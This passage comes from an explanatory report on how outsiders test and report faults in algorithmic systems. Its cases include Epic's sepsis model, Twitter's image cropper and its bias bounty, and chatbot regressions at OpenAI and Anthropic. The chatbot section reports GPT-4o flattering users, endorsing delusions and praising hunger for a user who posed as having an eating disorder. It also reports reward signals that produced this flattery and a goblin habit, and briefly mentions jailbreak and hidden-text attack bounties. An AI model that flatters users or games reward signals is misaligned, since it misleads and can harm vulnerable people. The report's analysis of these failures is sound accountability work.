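Wong and colleagues repeated the pre-treatment test, counting only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The AUC fell by at most 0.03 and stayed at or above 0.80 at every site. This is a large improvement on the old version's 0.47, though the patients and the definition of sepsis also differed. The alarm came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinicians' first order, depending on the site.

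Dutta and colleagues likewise report no significant loss of accuracy before treatment, but their evidence is less convincing. They date the onset of Sepsis-3 from the order for a culture or antibiotics, so their main analysis already excluded later scores, and excluding them again could hardly change the result. When they counted only scores from before the first lactate test, the AUC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75. But another measure of accuracy, which gives more weight to false alarms, improved, so this restriction may have changed which patients were left in the test.

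The model can also seem better than it is when staff receive its alerts, as they did at the four sites in the study by Wong and colleagues. An alert may lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, so the alert can help to create a recorded case and then be counted as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small. The Mass General Brigham and Tufts tests avoided the problem by running the model without showing anyone the scores.

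### One alarm or hundreds of predictions

The AUCs in the table are calculated per patient, but nurses receive individual alerts. In their patient-level test, Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. There were about six false alarms for each true one. They then went through each stay hour by hour and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each prediction. The AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alarms for each true one.

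The other teams got better results when they tested individual predictions. Wong and colleagues found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for sepsis within eight. Retraining may account for some of the difference. The method probably accounts for some too, since Tuttle and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results. Sepsis is most common soon after arrival, and this method gives a model no credit for predicting higher risk in those early hours than in later ones.

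In all three studies, most alarms were false. With a 12-hour limit, Wong and colleagues counted 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for some hours, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUC fell to 0.53. An early false alarm could silence a later true one. None of the three studies measured whether the new version saves lives.

### Does every hospital run a different system?

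In practice, a hospital that has retrained Epic's sepsis model has its own version of it. Epic supplies the list of inputs, the type of model and the training settings. Each hospital matches the inputs to its own records and trains the model on its own patients, which at Mass General Brigham meant about 250,000 visits. Two hospitals can then give different scores to identical patients. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory one of 37, so a score of 25 would set off the alarm at Michigan but not at Emory. "Version 2" therefore refers to a procedure for building a model, unlike the fixed snapshots that AI companies offer to programmers.

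This makes outside testing less useful to other hospitals. A good result at Emory shows that the recipe can work, but gives little evidence about the copy in a hospital that has never tested its own. It also makes the tests less independent. The team at Mass General Brigham tested a copy it had trained itself, though it used different patients for the test. Only the Tufts study examined a copy that other hospitals could use unchanged.

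Many hospitals have not adopted the new version. Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using it in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations were still using the original. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the original's alerts in two county emergency departments throughout 2023, after the new version had come out. The fault that outsiders reported in 2021 remains for patients in hospitals that still use the original.

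### Updates that the FDA approves in advance

Epic could replace its model without asking a regulator because the FDA had not reviewed the first version. A company with an authorised device may need a new review for a significant change, which is awkward for software that improves with retraining. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve predetermined change control plans, in which manufacturers describe future changes before making them.

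In a plan under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, the manufacturer lists the intended changes, explains how it will make and test each one, and assesses the risks and benefits. It must specify the test data and the result an update has to achieve. Once the FDA has approved the plan along with the device, the manufacturer doesn't need another application to release an update that follows the plan. This exemption doesn't cover an update that fails the test or a change that isn't in the plan. A plan can include changes that differ between hospitals, so it could in principle cover local retraining like Epic's.

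Under the guidance, manufacturers should tell users that a device has a plan and describe updates in its labelling, and the FDA's public summary of the device should outline the plan. But the full application is confidential, and the manufacturer keeps the test results for each update in its own files, which FDA inspectors can read but the public can't. An outside critic may therefore know that an update passed, but not by how much or on which patients. The plan also doesn't give researchers access to the device, though a hospital that uses it can run its own test, as Michigan did, if its contract allows it and it has the necessary records.

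The choice of test may matter more than whether an update passes it. Suppose a plan for a sepsis alarm allowed any retrained version with a patient-level AUC of at least 0.80. The copy at Tufts would have passed with 0.86, even though the researchers counted 24 false alarms for each true one when they checked every prediction.

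## Twitter's image cropper: from public complaints to a paid contest for critics

Anyone with a Twitter account could test the program that cropped photographs on the site using only pictures of two faces and an image editor, whereas researchers needed a hospital's patient records to test Epic's sepsis alarm. Many users ran such tests one weekend in September 2020. Within a year, Twitter had measured the bias they complained about, stopped cropping ordinary photographs in its phone apps, and paid outsiders to look for further faults.

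### How the program chose what to show

Twitter introduced the program in 2018 to make the photographs in its timeline a consistent size. An earlier version had looked for faces. The new one used a model that estimated saliency, or how likely people are to look at each part of a picture. Engineers had trained it on eye-tracking recordings of people viewing images. The model scored every point on a grid laid over the picture, and the program then trimmed the height or the width, keeping the highest-scoring point inside the crop. If the left and right sides had almost the same scores, it cropped to the middle instead.

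If the cropper scores two faces at opposite ends of a tall picture 0.81 and 0.80, the preview shows the first person and leaves out the second every time anyone posts the picture. In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), who worked at Twitter, use the term "argmax bias" for this complete exclusion based on a tiny difference in score. Millions of people may see the result if the picture is popular.

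### A test too small to find the bias

Twitter had checked the model for bias before release. According to Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), testers placed two faces in one image, in random order, and recorded which face contained the point the model scored highest. They ran 200 trials for each of four comparisons: white and Black, white and Indian, white and Asian, and male and female. They found no bias. Twitter published the method only after the complaints of 2020, and called the delay an oversight.

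Two hundred trials are too few to find a moderate bias. Even a model with no preference will rarely split them exactly in half, and the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 0.069,$$

so any result between about 43% and 57% looks like chance. Twitter later found that the model chose the white face over the Black one in 54% of pairs. A model with that preference would pass a 200-trial test about four times in five. For an 80% chance of catching it, the testers would have needed about 1,200 trials, which would have cost little more because a computer does the work. The later measurements used other photographs, so the original result may have been right for the faces in that test.

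### What users found, and what they could not know

The complaints began on a Friday night, when PhD student Colin Madland posted that Twitter's previews favoured his face over a Black colleague's. Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021) reports that by Monday users were testing faces of different races, sexes and ages, and that some posts drew hundreds of thousands of likes and retweets. In the best-known test, a user put Barack Obama and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell at opposite ends of a tall white strip, and the preview showed McConnell. Other users found previews that showed a woman's chest or legs instead of her face.

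Such posts can't show how often the model favours anyone, because people share the striking results and leave out the rest. If the model had no bias and 1,000 users each tried four pairs of faces, about 60 of them would see the model choose the lighter face every time, and they would have the most striking results to post.

One user who saw this problem ran 92 trials with faces from a research collection on a plain white background. The model selected the Black faces more often. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points, however, and the background may have affected the results more than the faces did.

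### The company's study and an outside one

Yee and her colleagues then repeated the pre-release test with 10,000 random pairs for each comparison, using photographs of celebrities from Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports that the model chose women over men in 58% of pairs and white people over Black people in 54%. The margin of error was one percentage point, but it accounts only for the random drawing of pairs. The collection had just 213 white women, so their photographs were reused many times, and a different 213 might have given a noticeably different result.

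When the researchers scored each photograph separately instead of joining two together, the preference for white men over Black men reversed, and the preference for white women shrank. The model's scores therefore depended on the whole picture. Most of the celebrity photographs had dark backgrounds, and Yee and colleagues suggest that light skin scored higher because it stood out against them. The user's test on a white background fits this explanation.

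Twitter published its code, so outsiders could run the model. In *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane copied the format of the Obama–McConnell picture, a tall strip with one face at each end and white space between them. They used research photographs with controlled lighting and neutral expressions, and made 500 pictures for each comparison.

| The model's choice | Twitter's study | Prabhu and colleagues |
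|---|---|---|
| White man over Black man | 52% | 59% |
| White woman over Black woman | 57% | 82% |
| White woman over Black man | 64% | 90% |

In the format that had upset users, the bias was much larger than in Twitter's figures. But Prabhu and colleagues warn against treating their own figures as the true ones. They found that changing the picture's shape, lighting or background could change which group the cropper favored, so a tester could get almost any result by choosing the right format.

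The two studies also had different results for crops of women's bodies. Twitter's researchers examined 100 tall photographs of each sex and found that at most three in each hundred were cropped away from the head, usually to something like the number on a sports shirt. Prabhu and colleagues chose 336 full-length photographs of women at red-carpet events, in front of logo-covered walls, and Twitter's crop centred on the body in 138 of them (41%). On the same photographs, Google's cropping program left out part of the face in three cases, and Apple's model in none. Both teams attributed Twitter's body crops to lettering and logos rather than to the bodies themselves, though the reason probably matters little to a woman whose face is cropped out. Each team's figure may be right for its own photographs.

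### Removing the feature

Twitter tested uncropped previews in March 2021 and in May began showing photographs of standard shapes uncropped to all users of its phone apps. Users could also preview how a picture would look before posting it. Twitter concluded that people, not an algorithm, should decide how to crop a photograph. Removing the automatic crop was a better repair than adjusting the model until it chose each group half the time, because it also dealt with the complaint that users had no say. But Tech Brew described the removal as still in progress that September, and photographs of unusual shapes, like the Obama–McConnell strip, were the hardest to show whole.

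### Seven thousand dollars for new faults

In July 2021 Twitter invited anyone to find more harms in the model it was abandoning. Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021) ran from July 30 to August 6 and gave entrants the model and the cropping code. Four judges from outside the team scored the entries. HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for other firms, handled the submissions.

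Security bounties usually pay according to how much damage a flaw could do. For this contest, Twitter's staff had to write a scoring guide that could compare different kinds of harm, such as a racial bias and a bias against a writing system. Points depended on the type of harm, the damage and the number of people affected, according to Tech Brew (2021). The guide had separate scoring for harms that an ordinary user might cause by accident and harms that someone could cause on purpose with a specially designed picture. Judges also considered entrants' explanations of why a harm mattered. The guide's designers wanted to draw attention to representational harms, such as stereotyping or leaving a group out of view, which researchers had studied less.

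Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student at the Swiss university EPFL, won the $3,500 first prize. He used StyleGAN2, an image generator, to make realistic faces, then altered them and checked which changes raised the model's score. The model gave higher scores to faces that looked slim, young and feminine, with smooth skin of a light or warm colour.

Twitter's study could not have found most of what Kulynych found, because it sorted photographs by race and sex using Wikidata, which has no entry for slimness or smooth skin. Kulynych also compared each face with an altered copy of itself, which keeps the pose and background nearly constant, whereas Twitter compared photographs of different people. But changing one feature in an image generator often changes others too, and results from artificial faces can't be used to estimate how many real photographs Twitter cropped unfairly.

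Other entrants tested for biases that Twitter had not. According to Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*, the runner-up found that the model rarely chose people with white hair, which supported Kulynych's result on age. The runner-up also examined group photographs that included disabled people. The third prize went to an entry showing that the model favoured English over Arabic writing in memes. Another entrant showed that it favoured emojis with lighter skin.

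The contest uncovered a wide range of faults in a week, but produced few reliable estimates of how often they occurred. It also depended on what Twitter chose to open to scrutiny. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter's algorithmic bias bounty could be the way forward* praised the experiment but said it fell far short of addressing the harm that biased algorithms do. The cropper was a minor part of Twitter compared with the algorithms that decide which posts people see, and the company spent a total of $7,000 on prizes.

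The contest did not lead to a repair that anyone could check. Twitter told reporters that its goal "was not to identify additional changes we need to make to our product", according to Hi-Network's *Twitter algorithmic bias bounty challenge unveils age, language and skin tone issues*. The company planned to use the scoring guide in its own risk assessments. Because Twitter had trained the model on public eye-tracking data, the findings may have been more useful to other companies that used the same data.

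### After the contest

Twitter had called the contest a one-off and did not hold another. Rumman Chowdhury's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team, which ran the contest, lasted little more than a year afterward. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and layoffs in November dissolved the team.

During the contest, Twitter warned that it would close any bias report sent to its permanent bounty programme as "Not Applicable". X, as the company is now called, still requires reports to that programme to show an effect on security, so someone who repeated Kulynych's experiment on one of X's current algorithms would not qualify for payment from it.

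Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that Chowdhury co-founded, later announced a series of ten bias bounties with support from Google's charitable arm. The first offered $10,000 in prizes for models that predict when a prompt will make a language model give a biased or false answer. Contests like these can train people to test AI systems, but a nonprofit can't make a provider fix the problems participants find.

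Large AI providers have mostly paid for reports of security flaws and deliberate attacks. In May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions. That summer OpenAI offered the same amount for one that worked on ten questions about biological and chemical dangers, and required participants to keep their findings confidential. In October 2025 Google opened an AI bounty that paid up to $20,000 for attacks such as hidden text that makes an assistant unlock someone's door. Google told people to report harmful or false answers through the product's feedback button instead. A user who noticed that a chatbot gave worse medical advice in Arabic would not have qualified for any of these payments, and might never have learned whether anyone read the complaint.

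Raji and Buolamwini, who had tested face-analysis products, helped to write a report on bug bounty programmes for the Algorithmic Justice League, which used Twitter's contest as a case study. According to Smith's summary in *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms* (2022), the report called for some guaranteed form of public disclosure and more protection for outside researchers.

### What the law protects

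Entrants in Twitter's contest had permission to attack the model. Testers without permission in the United States have to consider the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would no longer bring charges under this law for good-faith security research.

The policy leaves two large gaps for people who test AI. It covers only federal prosecution, so a company can still sue a researcher or close her account. It also concerns security, and many AI faults aren't security holes, such as a chatbot giving men and women different career advice. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the department's wording "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

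Losing an account may be the more likely penalty, and it also prevents the researcher from checking a later fix. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) describes a review that found none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection for outside testing. Their terms often prohibited it, and AI companies had suspended researchers who reported flaws. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates had asked for a safe harbor, a promise that people who test in good faith will not be sued, prosecuted or denied access.

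Rules written for security can also be a poor fit for AI research. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic asks testers to do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. One successful break-in proves a security hole, but researchers need about 1,200 trials to be reasonably sure of detecting that a model prefers white faces in 54% of pairs, and a provider's monitoring system might mistake those trials for abuse. Under the same policy, Anthropic expects researchers to notify it before they publish, though it says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing.

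In 2026 HackerOne proposed a standard promise, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts it displays a banner on its HackerOne profile and agrees not to take legal action over authorised research, and to support researchers if someone else does. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* named no company that had adopted it at launch. Each company also seems free to decide which research it authorises, so it could exclude tests it would find embarrassing.

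HackerOne has a commercial interest in the idea because companies pay it to host their bounty programmes, and more AI testing would bring it more business. The Stanford researchers, who had no such interest, had already argued for much the same protection.

### Who answers when a stranger reports a fault?

Legal protection doesn't ensure that anyone reads the report. Van Hove, van der Ham-de Vos and van Rijswijk-Deij (2023) measured this in *Your Vulnerability Disclosure Is Important To Us*, using a real security flaw in email, not AI. Some web-hosting companies let any customer send email that appeared to come from any other customer. The flaw affected half of the twelve Dutch ministries, so a criminal could have bought cheap web hosting and emailed citizens posing as the government.

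The researchers first reported the flaw to the seven hosting companies, and one fixed it. Most of the others ignored the report or said the system worked as designed. Another asked for a confidentiality agreement that allowed publication only after a repair, so the researchers could never have published if the company didn't fix the flaw.

They then wrote to the public bodies at risk. Belgian provinces and municipalities sent one reply to 48 emails within six months, and took no action. Dutch municipalities sent 16 replies to the first 37 emails. In February 2023 the team told 89 Dutch municipalities about a similar flaw in software from the company TOPdesk, and followed them for at least 90 days. Half had a written policy for such reports. About 17 of the 44 municipalities with a policy (just under 40%) solved the problem, compared with at most 13 of those without one (fewer than 30%). This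 difference could easily be due to chance.

A written policy may not help if the reporting channel doesn't work. One municipality's reporting form no longer existed. Another gave an email address that nobody outside the organisation could reach, and some required a Dutch government login, which excluded foreigners. An organisation with a broken form receives no reports and may conclude that it has no faults.

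Intermediaries also held reports back. The security service for Dutch municipalities promised to pass on the warning but had not done so three and a half months later. When van Hove and colleagues wrote to municipalities directly, some thanked them and fixed the problem.

More alarmingly, eleven municipalities searched the national population register for the person who had reported the flaw. Nine also retrieved data about that person's parents. Most did not know they had done this, and one explained that its system requested such data for every form. Other people who report flaws told the researchers that demands for personal information strongly affect whether they report at all.

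Several organisations reconsidered stalled reports after the researchers filed freedom-of-information requests or the national press covered the results. Brookes likewise found that journals acted more often on complaints that had become public.

Reports about AI behaviour will probably fare no better. The email flaw was easy to demonstrate, and Dutch public bodies had a duty to secure their email, whereas an AI provider that receives a complaint about bias can dispute whether the behaviour is a fault at all. Many municipalities said they could do nothing because another company ran the service, and a business that builds a product on someone else's language model is in the same position.

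### Evaluators inside the companies

Providers also choose some of their critics. OpenAI recruits a network of outside testers through applications, decides which projects to give them and may ask a member for as little as five to ten hours of work a year. Invited testers can see things that the public can't, and OpenAI and Anthropic have said that government researchers with access to their models found previously unknown vulnerabilities. But only people the provider selects can take part.

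In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to embed third-party evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI that month, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

Unlike any outsider, an evaluator embedded at Twitter in 2018 could have seen that 200 trials were too few and asked for more before release. Whether the public would have heard about it depends on the evaluator's contract, in particular on who pays, who can end the arrangement and what the evaluator may publish without the company's consent. On October 7, 2026, the promise was less than four weeks old, too recent to judge by results.

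## Two chatbot faults that internal tests missed and users noticed

In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought a new version of GPT-4o felt slightly off. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. OpenAI released the update anyway, then began to undo it three days later because the model was flattering users and agreeing with almost anything they wrote, a fault researchers call sycophancy. That August, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain of worse answers. Anthropic had not changed the models, but there were faults in the systems that ran them.

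### How an update taught GPT-4o to flatter

OpenAI explained the update twice. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, the company blamed the problem on giving too much weight to short-term user feedback. The developer Simon Willison called this account "relatively thin" in a blog post also titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. OpenAI's second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on May 2 and covers the training in much more detail.

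OpenAI updates a ChatGPT model by training it further. The model first learns to imitate good answers. It then writes its own answers, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals reward correctness or safety, for example, and others reward what users like. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data and changes to how the model uses memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

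A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an answer's total reward is

$$R = (1-w)Q + wA,$$

where $Q$ is the score from the main signal, $A$ is the score for user approval and $w$ is the weight on approval. An honest answer has $Q = 0.8$ and $A = 0.5$, and a flattering one has $Q = 0.6$ and $A = 0.9$. If one change raises $w$ from 0 to 0.2, the honest answer still wins, by 0.74 to 0.66. If a second change adds another 0.2, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, and the training begins to favour flattery. A developer who tested the two changes separately would have seen nothing wrong.

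OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

### What OpenAI's tests had shown

The update went through several kinds of formal review. The offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discourage it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users.

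OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. The expert testers hadn't named sycophancy as a problem, and some worried more about changes in tone and style, but a few said the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

OpenAI decided that a few testers' impressions were not enough to hold back an update that users liked. That decision was defensible, since an expert's vague unease is often wrong, but the A/B test was a poor check on this particular change. It measured approval through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Because the training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up ratings, a flattering model was likely to do well on the test. The testers' impressions did not depend on users' ratings, and OpenAI later said it should have paid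 closer attention to the testers.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. It didn't proactively announce the update because it expected users to notice little difference. It later admitted that its release notes had included too little information about the changes.

Users quickly noticed ChatGPT's sycophancy. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the chatbot praised virtually any idea and even supported delusions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test, first reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT supplied slogans in praise of hunger. Anyone could repeat this kind of test with a bad idea of their own and show the result in a screenshot.

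By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company had been watching its own usage data and users' feedback, so the public posts may not have been its only warning.

OpenAI then promised to change its release rules. Problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. OpenAI would also add sycophancy tests to the release process, give some updates to volunteers first, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

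The rollback removed the April changes, but neither account gives a sycophancy score for the withdrawn model or the restored one. Readers therefore can't tell how sycophantic the restored model was.

### Three faults in the servers behind Claude

Anthropic's problem took longer to find. In early August 2025 some users reported worse answers from Claude, but the company could not distinguish these reports from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation in late August, after the reports became more frequent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the reports to three overlapping bugs.

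| Fault | Models | Began | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | August 5 | Ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long texts |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | August 25 | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, or obvious errors in code |
| Faulty choice of words | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | August 25 or 26 | The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out of consideration |

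The third bug was the hardest to trace. A language model gives a probability to every next token, which is a word or part of one, and the serving software then picks from the most likely tokens. To save time, Anthropic's software used an approximate method to find these top candidates. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the problem until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause.

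Anthropic gives figures only for the first bug. It affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first. On August 29 a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers made the problem worse, and during the peak hour on August 31, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, while the bug was active had at least one message misrouted. Customers who reached Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud were much less affected. On Amazon's, the share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18%.

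These averages hide large differences between users, because a conversation that started on the wrong server tended to stay there. Suppose 1,000 people each send 20 messages and 0.8% of the answers, or 160, are bad. If the router assigned every message separately, about 15% of users would get a bad answer, usually only one. If it kept each conversation on one server, eight users would get 20 bad answers each and the other 992 would get none. Those eight would be certain that Claude had become much worse, and nearly everyone they asked would disagree.

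### Why Anthropic's checks didn't find the bugs

Anthropic normally tests a change with benchmarks, has engineers try it out, and releases it to a small group first. It says its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The decline would also have been hard to measure because so few requests were affected. If 0.8% of requests go wrong and half of those turn a right answer into a wrong one, a benchmark score falls by 0.4 percentage points. A score of 70% on 500 tasks has a margin of error of 4 points. The company would need about 200,000 tasks before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.4-point drop. The 16% peak would have been much easier to detect, but only in a test that ran during it and used the same router as customers.

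The company's privacy rules slowed the diagnosis because they limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback. Engineers therefore often had complaints about bad answers but not the answers. Relaxing the rules would have made debugging easier but reduced every user's privacy, including that of the large majority who never encountered a bug.

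Because each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms, users' reports didn't point to a single cause. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, Anthropic did not at first connect them with that day's routine traffic change. But users' reports helped with the third bug. Engineers had already undone the faulty change for Haiku 3.5 when they noticed complaints about Opus 3 that fitted the same bug, and they reversed the change for Opus 3 on September 12. Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), added Opus 3 to the incident the same day.

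OpenAI had made a deliberate change with an effect it hadn't measured, and could undo it by restoring an earlier version. Anthropic had to find and repair three separate bugs in the systems that served its models, so even a dated snapshot of Sonnet 4 would not have protected a programmer. The first bug had been active for about a month before Anthropic announced a fix. In the notice, which Willison (2025) quotes in *Anthropic status*, Anthropic said the bug affected "a small percentage" of requests.

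After the investigation, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous tests on the systems that serve customers, and better tools for tracing users' reports.

### Complaints that appear when nothing has changed

Users were right in both cases, but complaints of decline are also common when a model has not changed. Chance alone will produce many of them. Suppose a million people each give a chatbot ten tasks a week, and it has a constant 70% chance of succeeding at each task. About 47,000 of them will get four or fewer good results in any week. If one in 500 of these people complains online, there will be almost a hundred posts about a decline that never happened. Another 28,000 people will get ten good results, but few of them will post that the model has improved.

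Users' expectations also rise, and people who succeed with simple jobs tend to try harder ones. If a model completes 90% of simple jobs and 50% of hard ones, a user who moves from only simple jobs to an even mixture will see their success rate fall from 90% to 70%. Repeating a fixed set of questions, as Chen, Zaharia and Zou did with GPT-4 in 2023, avoids this problem.

Collections of complaints add another layer of selection. The AI Downside's *'Gotten Lazy'* (2026) gathers a week of Reddit posts accusing Perplexity, DeepSeek, Gemini, Codex and Claude of doing less than before. The AI Downside's *'Absolutely Horrendous'* (2026) appeared the following week, within a day of the release of Claude Fable 5.1, and takes its title from one user's opinion of that model. It acknowledges that other users defended the new models. Neither collection is evidence of decline, because the website had so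 many users' posts to choose from.

A wave of complaints still gives a provider some evidence of a fault. If 90% of faulty updates and 60% of sound ones cause a wave, and a fifth of all updates are faulty, a wave raises the chance of a fault from 20% to 27%. That might justify an investigation but not a rollback. A user's transcript with Thai characters in the middle of an English sentence is far stronger evidence, because neither bad luck nor high expectations can explain it.

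OpenAI investigated one such wave of complaints and found no single large fault. After it launched the model GPT-5-Codex on September 15, 2025, more and more users complained that Codex, its coding tool, had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how a team spent a week on the complaints. Everyone at OpenAI switched to the version that customers used. The team examined over 100 reports a day and tested the tool's hardware, prompts and past versions.

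It found several small faults. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Codex also did worse when it repeatedly summarised a long conversation to make room for more, and this was happening more often. Users had also connected more outside tools to Codex. Some of the decline may therefore have come from changes in how people used the product.

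Finding no large fault doesn't prove there was none. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the user johnzfitch reports a regression in Codex that he traced in January 2026 to a version released on October 1, a month before OpenAI finished its investigation. This is his own account, and the regression can't explain the complaints from September because it had not yet reached users.

### Right about the decline, probably wrong about the cause

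In spring 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD, published an analysis of more than 6,800 Claude Code sessions. According to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*, she found that the tool had begun to edit code before studying it properly and its work had got worse. She linked the decline to a change that hid the model's thinking, the notes it writes before it answers.

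The dates seemed to support Laurenzo. The blog VibeCodeHQ reports that Anthropic hid 1.5% of the thinking on March 5 and all of it by March 12, and that users independently reported a decline on March 8, when the hidden share passed half. Laurenzo also found that thinking varied more by time of day after the change and was worst at 5pm and 7pm Pacific time. She inferred that Anthropic was rationing thinking when demand was high.

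Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on the forum Hacker News as bcherny. He said the change affected only what users saw and did not reduce the thinking itself. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, gives a different explanation. On March 4, one day before it began hiding the thinking, Anthropic had lowered the tool's default effort setting from high to medium. Because the two changes came so close together, a correlation with one could easily be due to the other.

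Laurenzo's observation was therefore right, but her explanation was probably wrong. This conclusion depends on Anthropic's account, which users couldn't check because they could no longer see the model's thinking. People who replied to bcherny also asked about another possible cause, a feature that lets the model decide how long to think, which seemed to allow too little time. Anthropic's report does not list this feature among the causes.

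### Whether the promised tests caught later faults

Lowering the default effort was one of three changes that Anthropic blamed for the complaints of spring 2026. On March 26 it released a change meant to delete old thinking once from any session left idle for an hour. A bug made the tool delete it again at every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier decisions. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. On April 16 it added an instruction to keep answers short, but removed the instruction four days later because it hurt code quality.

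Anthropic's internal use and evaluations did not reproduce any of these problems at first, despite the promises it had made in September. Tests of the effort setting had correctly shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff and told users about it in the product, but many of them disliked it, and the company restored the higher setting after 34 days. The memory bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, partly because two unrelated experiments hid it from staff. The instruction to be brief passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations only after the complaints, and one of them showed a 3% drop.

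The September promises mainly concerned servers, and Anthropic says the servers and the API worked properly this time. The new tests may have prevented another fault of the kind seen in 2025, but the April report doesn't show whether they did. Some users told Fortune (2026) that they felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the complaints were based on real problems.

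Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the same version as customers, run a broad set of tests for every change to the system prompt, and release risky changes gradually.

Outsiders have built tests of their own, with mixed results. One ran 50 coding tasks a day. In a discussion of it in January 2026, Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, confirmed a fault that had lasted from January 26 to 28. A creator of the benchmark behind such tests objected that 50 tasks run once a day were too few. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a tracker that also uses 50 tasks a day, where a change must reach about 13.8 percentage points to be statistically significant. With 1,400 tasks the threshold is 2.3 points, so a 3-point drop like the one in April might show up in a month of results but not in a day's. Even if nothing changes, a daily test at the usual 5% significance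 level will give about 18 false alarms a year, half of them apparent declines.

OpenAI's later record is mixed too. Six weeks after the GPT-4o rollback, the company's automated monitoring caught the faulty version of o4-mini. But in November 2025 users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking the model's verbal habits. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1's launch. The company did not think this was serious until a later model, GPT-5.4, mentioned goblins even more often.

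The cause was again a reward signal. OpenAI had trained its models to adopt an optional "Nerdy" personality, and the signal used for this tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. Nerdy answers made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per answer as the rest. The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, probably because OpenAI reused some of the model's writing as training data.

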